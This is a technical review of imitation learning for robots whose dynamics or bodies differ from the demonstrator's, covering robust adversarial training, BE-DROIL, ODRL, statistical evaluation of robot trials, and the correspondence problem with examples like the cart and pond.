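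Like GAT's action transformation, the opponent can't produce a movement that no simulated action produces. This limitation affects even Viano and colleagues' navigation task, in which a slip sometimes replaces the agent's action and moves the agent 0.1 towards the low-reward area. The agent's longest possible step is 0.071, so the opponent can only imitate a shorter slip.

Tessler and colleagues also proposed an adversary that adds to the action instead of replacing it. They compare replacement to a sudden push and addition to a constant interfering force. An additive adversary can represent the heavy cart exactly, because a cart of mass 2 pushed with a force of 1 accelerates like a cart of mass 1 pushed with a force of 1 and opposed by a force of 0.5.

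Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to whole robots in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They show that randomizing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as disturbing the joint torques, but only in ways the simulator's equations allow. A simplified motor model, for example, can't reproduce some kinds of friction or the slack in a gear, whatever its parameters. They therefore generate disturbances of limited size with a small neural network that has new random weights in every practice run. They report that policies trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than policies trained with existing methods, including on a real 100 kg humanoid. The robot was following speed commands rather than a demonstrator, but the same disturbances could be used while training an imitator.

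### How well the opponent worked

In Viano and colleagues' main tests, the standard MuJoCo robots stood in for real ones. The simulator's versions had 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times their mass or joint friction. The mass tests covered five robots, and the separate results for each friction level covered three. Each result is the average of three training runs.

They tried seven values of $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.999. The best of these beat ordinary GAIfO in 36 of the 40 combinations of robot and mismatch. This is weak evidence for the robust version, because even if $\alpha$ made no difference, the best of seven settings would beat an eighth about 35 times out of 40 by luck. The robust version also won in all eight cases where the simulator was accurate. Tessler and colleagues similarly found gains without any disturbance and suggest that the adversary acts as a regularizer, but here the choice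 among seven settings could also explain the wins.

The better evidence is the size of the gains, which Viano and colleagues describe as clear, and their repeat of the navigation tests with fresh training runs. The repeat suggested that selecting the best $\alpha$ had not inflated the navigation results. The researchers didn't report a similar repeat for the MuJoCo robots.

The best $\alpha$ had no simple relationship to the size of the mismatch, so knowing the mismatch alone would not have been enough to choose it. For HalfCheetah, the best value was 0.999 at every level of friction. For Hopper, it was 0.9 when the simulated robot had half the real mass and 0.999 when it had double.

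### Distributionally robust offline imitation

An offline learner has no simulator in which an opponent could act. Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, use only recorded states and actions from one environment. Their method, BE-DROIL, considers all dynamics $P$ that stay within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the recorded environment's dynamics $P_0$, for every state and action:

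$$\mathcal P=\big\{P:\;D_{\text{TV}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\leq\delta\;\text{ for all }s,a\big\}$$

This set is more general than the opponent's, because the altered outcomes need not be ones that some action could produce. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E^P}\big[L_\pi(s)\big]$$

where $\rho_E^P$ is the distribution of states that the demonstrator's policy would visit under $P$, and $L_\pi(s)$ is the learner's error in predicting the demonstrator's action.

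The objective protects against unfamiliar states but doesn't adapt the actions. If the demonstrator pushed a light cart with force 1, a perfect BE-DROIL policy would also push the heavy cart with force 1. The method therefore makes sense only if the demonstrator's own policy would still work reasonably well under the changed dynamics.

Since nobody can sample from the altered dynamics, Agrawal and colleagues search over visitation distributions instead. They prove that a change of at most $\delta$ in the dynamics moves the distribution over $(s,a,s')$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The adversary may choose any distribution $\rho$ near the recorded one that satisfies the balance equation

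$$\sum_{s'}\rho(s,a,s')=\pi_E(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}\rho(\bar s,\bar a,s)\Big]$$

This is the earlier requirement that visits to each state balance starts and arrivals there. Without it, the adversary could put all its weight on a state that the demonstrator rarely reaches. DRBC, an earlier method, can be too pessimistic because it lacks this condition. Because the distribution includes $s'$, the equation does not contain the unknown dynamics.

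The adversary's choice then amounts to a weight $w$ for each recorded transition, and the learner clones the recorded actions with those weights. The weight depends on

$$e=L_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$$

where a network learns $Q$ to enforce the balance equation. Roughly, $e$ is high when a transition leads to more imitation error than usual. With the distance measure in the experiments,

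$$w=\max\big(0,\;1+\tanh^{-1}(2e/\tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights react. A transition with $e/\tau=0.3$ gets a weight of 1.69, and one with $e/\tau=-0.3$ gets 0.31. Training alternates between updating $Q$ and $\tau$ and updating the policy.

The theoretical bound $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ guarantees little by itself. With $\gamma=0.99$, it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at $\delta=0.01$. Reweighting also can't provide the correct action for a state missing from the recording.

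The method also has a difficulty when the recorded world is deterministic. Each recorded state and action has only one outcome, so the starting states determine all later visits. The balance equation then holds exactly only if every weight is 1, which reduces the method to ordinary behavioural cloning. The simulated robots in the tests are essentially deterministic, so any benefit there must come from approximations, perhaps because the $Q$ network enforces the equation only loosely.

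### BE-DROIL under changed dynamics

Agrawal and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 8,000 recorded samples per robot, then changed properties such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor range. On Hopper, behavioural cloning failed even after moderate changes. DRBC's returns declined steadily as the changes grew, while BE-DROIL kept high returns until the changes became extreme. BE-DROIL was also the most stable on Ant and Walker.

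On HalfCheetah, BE-DROIL did best under changed stiffness but lost more return than DRBC when damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to using settings tuned on Ant, whereas DRBC's were tuned for each robot. Cloning and BE-DROIL also differed in learning rate, batch size and length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The reported spreads cover 100 runs of a trained policy, so they give little indication of how much results would vary between separate training attempts.

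BE-DROIL compares less favourably in a follow-up paper, *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026). The method in this paper starts from a model that contains policies for many tasks, pretrained on a large log of exploration. Four demonstrations are enough to select a policy from the model, and a robust version makes the selection with the same kind of worst-case objective as BE-DROIL. On a Walker with added mass, even the non-robust selection substantially outperformed BE-DROIL until the added mass became large, when BE-DROIL matched or slightly exceeded it. The robust selection outperformed both throughout. Selection took at most 10 minutes per task, excluding pretraining, while BE-DROIL took over six hours. However, the demonstrations came from a pretrained model of the same type, which probably favoured the selection methods.

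### The price of a wider set

Return to the cart that has to commit to one force. Its mass is probably 1 but might be higher. The table shows how far each worst-case policy misses the target distance of 0.5:

| Masses in the set | Chosen force | Miss at mass 1 | Miss at mass 2 | Miss at mass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
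| 1 to 4 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Each wider set of masses reduces the miss for heavier carts but increases it for the cart the learner will probably face. Preparing for a mass of 4 reduces the miss at that mass by only 0.08, while increasing it by 0.30 for the likely cart.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar found the same trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot whose task was to jump. With a narrow set, the robot's return fell sharply when the ground's stiffness changed. A wide set made this decline more gradual but modestly reduced the return on the original ground. They tried widths from 0.2 to 1 and chose 0.8 for all their experiments.

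### Choosing the width

A sensible set of dynamics is centred on the best estimate and is about as wide as the uncertainty in that estimate. If a scale measures the robot's mass to within 2% but the robot may carry up to 5 kg, the range of masses should reflect the load. Cha and colleagues note that people usually take the centre from system identification or the manufacturer's data.

The next step is to train policies on ranges of several widths and compare them under the likely dynamics and the worst dynamics that seem plausible. Training slightly beyond the expected range may help. *AffordSim* (2026) varied the positions of objects, not the dynamics, when training robot arms to put a banana on a plate. The real positions varied within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 30% of trials after training on a 10 cm window, 50% at 20 cm and 40% at 30 cm. Each figure covers only ten trials,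 and the wider windows came with more demonstrations, so this is weak evidence for any particular margin.

Brief access to the target makes $\alpha$ much easier to choose. Viano and colleagues chose it by testing one finished policy per setting in the target, which takes far less target data than training there.

No choice of width will help if the set contains dynamics that need incompatible actions. Suppose the cart may miss its goal by at most 0.2. A force between 1.2 and 1.4 is acceptable for masses of both 1 and 2. A mass of 4 needs a force of at least 2.4, which would send the cart of mass 1 more than twice as far as it should go. In that case, it is better to weigh the cart, or to log a few target transitions and use them to correct the simulator. Another option is to give the policy a memory of its recent motion, so that it can push harder when the cart starts slowly.

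## Testing a policy after transfer

A policy that does well in training can still fail in the target, so it has to be tested there. The procedure below builds on the advice for physical robots from Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*:

1. Before the first trial, write down what counts as success and choose a separate measure of distance to the demonstrated states.
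2. Choose a set of starting conditions and use the same set for every policy.
3. Run all the policies in one session, in mixed order, with an evaluator who doesn't know which policy is running.
4. Include the four comparisons described below.
5. Record the number of trials, the number of successes, the distances and the way each failure happened.
6. Repeat this with several separately trained policies per method and several sizes of mismatch.
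7. Count all the target data that each method used.

In step 1, a vague definition of success can lead evaluators to judge the same trial differently. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one a success.

A policy's measured success rate also depends on the starting conditions. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials, but both always succeeded from three of the starting conditions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had faced mostly easy starts and the other mostly hard ones, the comparison would not have shown which was better.

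### Success and resemblance can disagree

A robot can match nearly every demonstrated position and still fail, for example by carrying a cup along the demonstrated path and dropping it just before the end. The heavy cart with the weak motor falls behind the demonstrator but still reaches 0.5, which is a success if the task allows a little extra time.

In the point-mass test in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, distance from the feasible demonstrations and success rate favor different methods. The distance is the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point on either path and the nearest point on the other. With five different demonstrated paths, WGAIfO's policies stayed closer to the feasible demonstrations than GAIfO's did (1.74 against 2.83), but they succeeded less often (20% against 50%). Each method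 had only 20 trained policies, so both differences could be due to chance.

If success is high but the distance is large, the learner is doing the task differently from the demonstrator, and someone should check that its way is acceptable. If success is low but the distance is small, the problem is probably something that barely affects the distance, such as the timing of a grip.

Recording which sub-goals a policy completes helps to show where it fails. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials, but it flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed at the next step, picking the pancake up.

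### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same method without mismatch | The method would have done this badly anyway |
| Direct transfer without correction | The mismatch was too small to matter |
| An expert trained in the target | The target body can't do the task |
| Simple cloning | Copied actions would have worked just as well |

Gangwani and Peng's HalfCheetah results show why the comparison without mismatch is useful. The demonstrator's return was 7500, and I2L reached 3975 with a body of doubled density, a gap of 3525. I2L reached only 5240 when the bodies were identical, so 2260 of that gap was present without the change in density. The failures of GAIL and AIRL on SAIL's altered Ants were uninformative for the same reason.

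In direct transfer, the experimenter runs the uncorrected policy in the target environment. If it does as well as the corrected one, the correction wasn't needed. If the corrected policy also trained for longer, the uncorrected one should get the same extra training. A human demonstrator has no policy to transfer, so the experimenter can instead use a policy that imitates the human in an uncorrected simulator.

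The return of an expert trained in the target environment with the true reward is a more realistic ceiling than the demonstrator's return, because a heavier body may be unable to run as fast. If this expert fails, the task may still be possible. *ODRL* reports that SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned nothing useful in five million steps on altered robot hands, while DARC, which also used data from the original hand, produced working policies.

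Behavioral cloning takes little compute and sometimes performs best, as it did on SAIL's light Ant. If the demonstrations contain no actions, BCO can serve as the cloning baseline.

### Size of the mismatch and amount of target practice

Testing at a single size of mismatch reveals little about where a method stops working. Retraining at each size tests how well the method adapts, while testing one trained policy at every size shows how well that policy tolerates unexpected dynamics. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* reports a test of the second kind, in which a Hopper policy faced increasingly restricted joints. The policy lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. A policy trained on a tenth as much target data lost more at every level.

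Tests also need to vary the kind of mismatch. In Gangwani and Peng's tests, doubling the body's density cut GAIfO's return on the Walker from 3122 to 378, while tripling the joint friction raised it to 3858. The pattern reversed on the Ant, where GAIfO's return was 3667 with doubled density and 380 with tripled friction. A paper that tested only one of these changes on one robot could have concluded either that GAIfO copes well with mismatched dynamics or that it copes badly.

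Methods also differ widely in how much they practise in the target environment. Gangwani and Peng's learners practised for five million steps in the tests without mismatch, which would take a robot about 28 hours at 50 actions a second. ODRL allows 100,000 target steps, or about 33 minutes at the same rate. The fairest way to compare methods is to plot target performance against target steps, so that readers can see which works best with the amount of data they can collect.

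When researchers count the steps a method takes in the target environment, they should include those used to diagnose the mismatch, tune settings and choose between candidate policies. In the first round of grounded action transformation (GAT) on the NAO robot, 50 of the 65 real walks were tests of candidate policies. Researchers should also report whether the method had access to rewards in the target environment.

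### What ten trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ trials, so its observed success rate is $\hat p=k/n$. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with this result, meaning that

$$|\hat p-p|\leq z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Solving for $p$ gives the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

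For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is $(0.992\pm0.314)/1.384$, or about 49% to 94%. For 2 in 10, it is about 6% to 51%. Ten successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result in ten trials.

The intervals for 8 and 2 successes overlap slightly, but by Fisher's exact test, equally good policies would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

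Detecting a small difference between two policies' success rates takes far more trials than detecting a large one. *Physical AI* estimates that an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials per task for differences under 10 percentage points. By contrast, about 15 trials per policy would usually be enough to distinguish 75% from 15%.

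Choosing the best of several policies makes a small sample even less reliable. If ten policies each have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested ten times, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them will succeed in 8 or more trials. The chosen policy therefore needs new trials to estimate its success rate.

Checking the results after every trial and stopping as soon as one policy looks better is also misleading. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks. According to *Physical AI*, one such test, designed for 10 to 50 trials, reduced the number needed by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of a task completed, which can reduce the number of trials further because each trial provides more information.

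### Pooling the quadruped trials

The October 2026 test on the Go2 had ten trials in each of four settings. In two of them, EF-GAIfO succeeded 8 times and GAIfO twice, so the intervals are the ones just calculated. Pooling all four settings makes them much narrower:

| Method | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| EF-GAIfO | 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |
| GAIfO | 6 of 40 | 7% to 29% |
| WGAIfO | 6 of 40 | 7% to 29% |

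Trials from the four settings can be pooled even if some settings are harder than others, as long as the aim is to estimate the average over these settings. Pooling also assumes that the trials are independent. A slippery floor or a low battery could affect many trials in a row, and the 40 trials would then contain less information than 40 independent ones.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganized, it failed in all eight trials from the same starting conditions. Pooling the trials gives a success rate of 46% (13 of 28), which is misleading because the policy's rate was 65% before the change and 0% after it.

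The pooled intervals also apply only to the policies that ran on the robot, apparently one per method. In simulation, five WGAIfO policies averaged 34.8% on the first target with a spread of 47.7 points, as would happen if two of them succeeded about 87% of the time and the other three always failed. WGAIfO's result on the robot could therefore depend heavily on which policy the researchers used. Finding out would require testing several trained WGAIfO policies on the robot, not just running more trials with the same ones. EF-GAIfO and GAIfO varied much less between training runs (spreads of 9.2 and 14.2 points), so the comparison between those two is more convincing.

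### Another simulator or the real robot

Testing in a second simulator makes most of this procedure easy. Experimenters can repeat a starting state exactly, change one physical property at a time, train an expert in the target and run thousands of trials. But the two simulators may share mistakes, such as treating flexible parts as rigid, which a test between them won't reveal. A hardware test is more relevant because it includes every source of mismatch at once, along with sensor errors and delays, but this also makes failures harder to explain.

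In the Go2 experiments, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 86% of simulated trials, averaged over the four settings, compared with 38% for GAIfO and 34% for WGAIfO. EF-GAIfO also performed best on the real robot, but GAIfO's simulated success rate was well above the range consistent with the robot trials.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulator reconstructed from real scenes. On a toy-packing task, one policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. In some other cases, the simulator matched the robot's trend but not its success rates. Each saved version of a policy had only 16 to 27 trials, so chance accounts for some of the difference. A simulator like this can help choose which version to test on the robot, even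 if its success rates are wrong.

Checking whether a simulator is good enough for this requires running the same policies in simulation and in the real world. A high correlation between the two sets of results isn't sufficient. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual Pearson correlation doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. Suppose three policies succeed in 10%, 80% and 85% of real trials, and in 12%, 85% and 80% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.99, but the simulator ranks the top two policies in the wrong order.

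Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real ones needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. The basic idea is to run some trials both in simulation and in reality, from matching starts, and use the average difference to correct the simulated success rate. For example, if a policy succeeds in 70% of many simulated trials, and in 20 paired trials it succeeds 15 times in simulation and 12 times in reality, the 15-point difference lowers the estimate to 55%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), pairing saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the paired outcomes are highly correlated, and none if the correlation is near zero.

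### ODRL

Many papers on changed dynamics build their own test environments, so their results are hard to compare. *ODRL* provides a common set of 122 simulated tasks, each of which has an original version (the source) and an altered one (the target):

| Group | Tasks | What changes in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker | 80 | Friction, gravity, joint range or limb size |
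| Ant in a maze | 18 | The layout of the maze |
| Robot hand using a pen, door, hammer or ball | 24 | Finger joint range or finger size |

The changes come in several sizes, and the source and target can each be a live environment or a fixed log. The score is the return in the target, on the usual scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

No method was best across all kinds of change in a comparison on 24 of the tasks. The methods could interact with both environments during training, with one million source steps, 100,000 target steps and five training runs. PAR, which penalizes source transitions that don't fit a learned representation of the target, did best on the walking robots but failed with the hand. DARC was one of only two methods that did comparatively well with the hand. No method achieved a meaningful return in the mazes.

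SAC did well on many tasks when it trained on data from both environments with no correction, which is a good reason to include an uncorrected comparison in every test. A larger change wasn't always harder to handle, since almost every method did well on an Ant with severely restricted ankles. Performance in the source was also a poor guide to performance in the target. On an Ant with half the friction, DARC did well in the source but poorly in the target, while another method did well in the target despite a weak result in the source.

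ODRL's methods learn from the task reward, so its results don't show how well a learner would do with demonstrations alone. ODRL doesn't measure distance to a demonstrator, and its source and target always have the same state and action variables. It also changes only one property at a time and includes no real robots.

Parts of it could be adapted, though. The source logs include expert runs of the walking robots, and removing the actions and rewards would turn these into state-only demonstrations. The learner could then practise for 100,000 steps in the target without seeing a reward, and the experimenter would use the reward only to score the finished policy. The tasks with restricted joints would be especially useful because the learner could not perform some of the demonstrated moves. The mazes would pose a different problem, since a route recorded in the original maze may run into a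 wall in the new one.

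## Whether matching states captures what the demonstrator wanted

A learner can match every demonstrated state and still not do what the demonstrator wanted. The argument for matching states is that they record outcomes, which usually matter more than motor commands. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a slow robot imitating a fast one in a maze can't execute the fast robot's actions, but it can still learn the way through from the fast robot's path.

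This is a good reason to ignore actions that were only a means to an end. But many of the states may also have been only a means to an end, and a recording doesn't show which ones.

### When the learner's abilities or costs differ

A weaker learner, such as the cart with the weak motor, often does best to get as close as it can to the demonstrator's states. But suppose a demonstrator jumps across a ditch 2 metres wide and half a metre deep, and the learner can jump only 1.8 metres. If the learner jumps, it lands in the ditch, 0.54 metres from where the demonstrator landed. If it stays on the near edge, it is 2 metres away. State matching therefore favours jumping, although the demonstrator would presumably prefer the learner to stay where it is.

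A learner that is more capable than the demonstrator has a different problem. Suppose a demonstrator walks around a pond in 12 steps: four sideways, four forward and four sideways back. The learner can swim straight across in four. Because it can also reproduce every step of the detour, methods for infeasible transitions make no correction, and state matching trains it to walk around. This wastes eight steps if the demonstrator took the detour only because it couldn't swim, but the learner should also walk around if the demonstrator was protecting the pond, perhaps because birds nest there.

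The learner may also have different costs. Suppose a cart has to travel 0.5 from rest under a constant force, and the demonstrator dislikes both delay and effort. Each second costs 3, and each second of pushing also costs the square of the force. A cart of mass $m$ that takes $t$ seconds needs a force of $m/t^2$, so the total cost is

$$3t+\frac{m^2}{t^3}$$

| Cart and choice | Force | Seconds | Cost |
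|---|---|---|---|
| Light cart, cheapest | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavy cart, matching the light cart's states | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Heavy cart, cheapest | 1 | 1.41 | 5.66 |

Matching the demonstrator's states perfectly raises the heavy cart's cost function 24% above its minimum. The cart reaches the minimum by applying the same force as the demonstrator for longer. State-only demonstrations give no direct evidence about how much the demonstrator cared about effort.

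Risks can differ in the same way. A sure-footed demonstrator may walk 30 cm from the water's edge. A learner whose feet sometimes slip by 40 cm should keep further away, but state matching rewards it for walking the same path.

### Two explanations of one demonstration

More demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal why the demonstrator walked around the pond. Let $A$ be the explanation that the demonstrator can't swim and $B$ the explanation that the demonstrator is protecting the pond. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ independent demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_n$,

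$$\frac{P(B\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)}{P(A\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(D_i\mid B)}{P(D_i\mid A)}$$

Both explanations predict the detour with certainty, so every factor in the product is 1. If they seemed equally likely before the first demonstration, they are still equally likely after a thousand. This holds even if the demonstrator occasionally takes a wrong turn on the bank, as long as that wrong turn is just as likely under both explanations.

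Recording the actions wouldn't help either, because both explanations also predict the same steps. A demonstration in different circumstances would help. If the pond froze, a demonstrator who couldn't swim could walk across the ice, but one who was protecting the pond might still go around.

### The correspondence problem

Researchers who study imitation in animals and robots call this difficulty the correspondence problem, and they were discussing it long before most of the methods for mismatched dynamics appeared. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe an imitator that observes a behaviour passing through a series of subgoals and has to find actions that take its own, possibly different, body through corresponding subgoals.

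They define a correspondence as a pair of relations, one between the two agents' states and one between their sequences of actions. It must satisfy one condition: if the agents start in corresponding states and carry out corresponding actions, they end in corresponding states. This condition usually leaves many possibilities. The light and heavy carts have at least two exact correspondences:

| What corresponds | First correspondence | Second correspondence |
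|---|---|---|
| Position | The same | The same |
| Speed | The same | The heavy cart's is lower by a factor of 1.41 |
| Force | The heavy cart's is double | The same |
| Duration | The same | The heavy cart's is longer by a factor of 1.41 |

The first is ordinary state matching. The second includes the lowest-effort choice in the effort example. Both satisfy the condition exactly, so the mathematics alone can't determine which one to use.

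Nehaniv and Dautenhahn therefore add a measure of error. They divide the demonstration into $k$ parts, where part $i$ consists of actions $t_i$ that lead to state $y_i$. The imitator carries out actions $s_i$, which lead to state $x_i$, and tries to keep the total error low:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big)$$

$d$ and $k$ determine what counts as imitation. If $d$ ignores states, only the actions matter, which is called mimicry, and if it ignores actions, only the states matter. With $k=1$ and a $d$ that compares positions, only the end result counts, so the learner at the pond can swim across without error, but with $k=12$ it has to walk around.

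Whether two behaviours match depends on the observer, who may be the demonstrator, the imitator or a third party. If someone unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, a good imitation might require the same care, or it might only require opening the package. For a robot, the natural choice of observer is the person it is supposed to help, but that person's standard usually isn't in the recorded demonstration.

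In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) list five questions for research on imitation: whom to imitate, when, what, how, and how to evaluate the attempt. On what to imitate, they distinguish between states, actions and effects. Their example is a robot that learns to paint walls by watching people. It could copy every brush stroke, or throw a bucket of paint at the wall if that covered it evenly. They suggest evaluating the result by whether the paint covers the whole wall without staining the windows or the carpet. Throwing the paint would probably stain one or the other. But a robot that has only watched tidy painters has no direct evidence that a clean carpet was part of the goal.

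### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | Information it needs | Result at the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Match only chosen features or subgoals | Which ones matter | The learner crosses if only the destination matters |
| Follow only some of the demonstrated states | Which ones the learner can reach | The learner still walks around |
| Collect demonstrators with different abilities | Who could have crossed | Swimmers who walk around suggest a reason to avoid the water |
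| Infer constraints | The task, and what the demonstrator could have done | The learner avoids the water if the demonstrator could have crossed |
| Ask | An answer from someone who knows | The learner takes the right route |

Matching fewer features or subgoals gives the learner more freedom. Alissandrakis and colleagues studied this with chess pieces that imitate each other's movements on an empty board. A piece can try to match just the Queen's final square, every square where it stopped, or every square it passed over. When the Queen moves three squares to the side, a Bishop can't land on the same square because that square is the wrong colour. The Bishop ends on a neighbouring square and carries the error over to its next move.

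The distance measure also mattered. Suppose a Rook's target is three squares up and three to the right. If the distance is the sum of the two differences, the Rook reaches it in two moves. If the distance is the larger of the two, no single move reduces it, so a Rook that moves only when it gets closer stays where it is.

Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020), in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, designed a distance measure for two simulated arms with different bodies. They found that it worked well both for matching still poses and as the training signal for movements. But a measure of how similar two arms look is only useful if the pose matters, and when the task is to put a cup on a table, the cup's position is more important.

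### Selective imitation

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *To Follow or not to Follow*, let the learner choose which demonstrated states to follow. Their method, SILO, has two policies. The upper policy picks one of the next five demonstrated states as a subgoal, and the lower policy tries to reach it. If $o_t$ is the learner's current observation and $i$ is the position of the last subgoal in the demonstration, the upper policy's choice is

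$$g=\arg\max_{i<j\leq i+5}\;\gamma^{\,j-i-1}\,Q(o_t,o_j^{\text{demo}})$$

where $Q$ estimates how many more subgoals the learner will reach if it aims for state $j$ next. With $\gamma=0.99$, skipping a state carries a small penalty. The upper policy earns 1 for each subgoal that the lower one reaches. If the lower policy fails to reach a subgoal, the run ends, so the upper policy learns to avoid states that are out of reach. The learner can take as many actions as it needs between subgoals, so it doesn't have to keep the demonstrator's pace.

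In the simulated tests with robot arms, the demonstrator was a Baxter and the learner a Sawyer. In one task, an obstacle stood in every path the Baxter had pushed a block along. In another, the Sawyer had to pick up a block and move it, but had a shorter reach than the Baxter. In a third, cursors assembled furniture, and in a fourth, a real Sawyer followed a person's demonstrations of pushing a block. The table gives the share of demonstrations in which the learner reached the final state and, in brackets, the share of all demonstrated states it reached.

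| Method | Pushing past an obstacle | Pick and place | Furniture assembly | Real pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every state in order | 0% (42%) | 0% (68%) | 0% (30%) | Not tested |
| Skip states at random | 13% (17%) | 23% (57%) | 10% (20%) | 10% (20%) |
| SILO | 70% (50%) | 95% (81%) | 40% (41%) | 25% (50%) |

Strict following failed every time, even when the learner reached two thirds of the demonstrated states. In pick and place, 289 of its 300 failures came from aiming for a state the learner couldn't reach. Each simulated result covers 100 new demonstrations for each of three trained policies, so SILO's advantage in simulation is convincing. The real-world test is much weaker evidence because it had only 20 demonstrations. SILO completed five and random skipping completed two, so the difference could easily be luck.

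Lee and colleagues also observed a learner that reached a demonstrated state in the wrong way. In the pick-and-place task, the second demonstrated state had the block slightly above the table. A learner without the upper policy reached that state by pressing the block into the table until it popped up, instead of picking it up.

SILO chooses states the learner can reach, whether or not they matter to the task. In the pond example, it would walk around the pond, because the learner can reach every state on the detour and each one earns a reward. It can also skip an essential step. Suppose a painter dips a brush in a pot and then paints a wall, but the robot can't reach the pot. If the state records only the brush's position, SILO may skip the pot and move a dry brush over the wall. EF-GAIfO, the method in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation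 under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), has the same limitation, because it uses the learner's experience to weight transitions by feasibility alone.

### Demonstrators with different abilities

A demonstrator who can swim provides evidence that a non-swimmer can't. Suppose the first demonstrator was equally likely to have walked around the pond because it is protected or because they couldn't swim, and that everyone would obey a rule against crossing it. Without a rule, say 20% of swimmers would still walk around to stay dry. Seeing one swimmer walk around then raises the probability that the pond is protected from 50% to $1/1.2$, or 83%, and seeing a second raises it to 96%. Seeing a swimmer cross would rule out protection.

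Burnwal and colleagues distinguish between collections of demonstrations from experts whose performance varies and collections from experts with different skills. Either kind of variety is useful here only if it changes which routes were available. For example, ten people who can't swim will all take the detour, even if they walk at different speeds.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses what two or three experts reveal about a shared reward when their dynamics or discount factors differ. The shared reward is an important assumption. Swimmers may all avoid the pond because they dislike cold water, which would not be a reason for a waterproof robot to avoid it. The calculation above also treats the swimmers as independent, so the 96% would be too high if they avoid the water for a common reason.

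### Inferring constraints

Another approach is to look for something the demonstrator avoids even though it would help with the task. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns such constraints from one agent and applies them to others, much as a speed limit applies to every vehicle. In one test, constraints learned from a simulated Ant's demonstrations were given to a point robot with a different task and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Only agents with these constraints reached expert-level performance. Two simpler ways of learning constraints prohibited too much, and the agents that used them earned less reward than an agent trained without regard to constraints.

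*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated this transfer test with a new method, which did slightly better than the 2020 one. These results are encouraging because a learner can obey a constraint even if its movements look nothing like the demonstrator's. It only has to stay out of the places the demonstrator avoided, not copy the demonstrator's path.

Constraint inference can still mistake inability for a rule, because it has to compare the demonstrations with what the demonstrator could have done without the constraint. Suppose a demonstrator who can't swim walks around a pond. If the method's model of the demonstrator wrongly allows swimming, the method will infer that the pond is off limits. Once the model correctly rules out swimming, the detour needs no further explanation and provides no evidence of a constraint.

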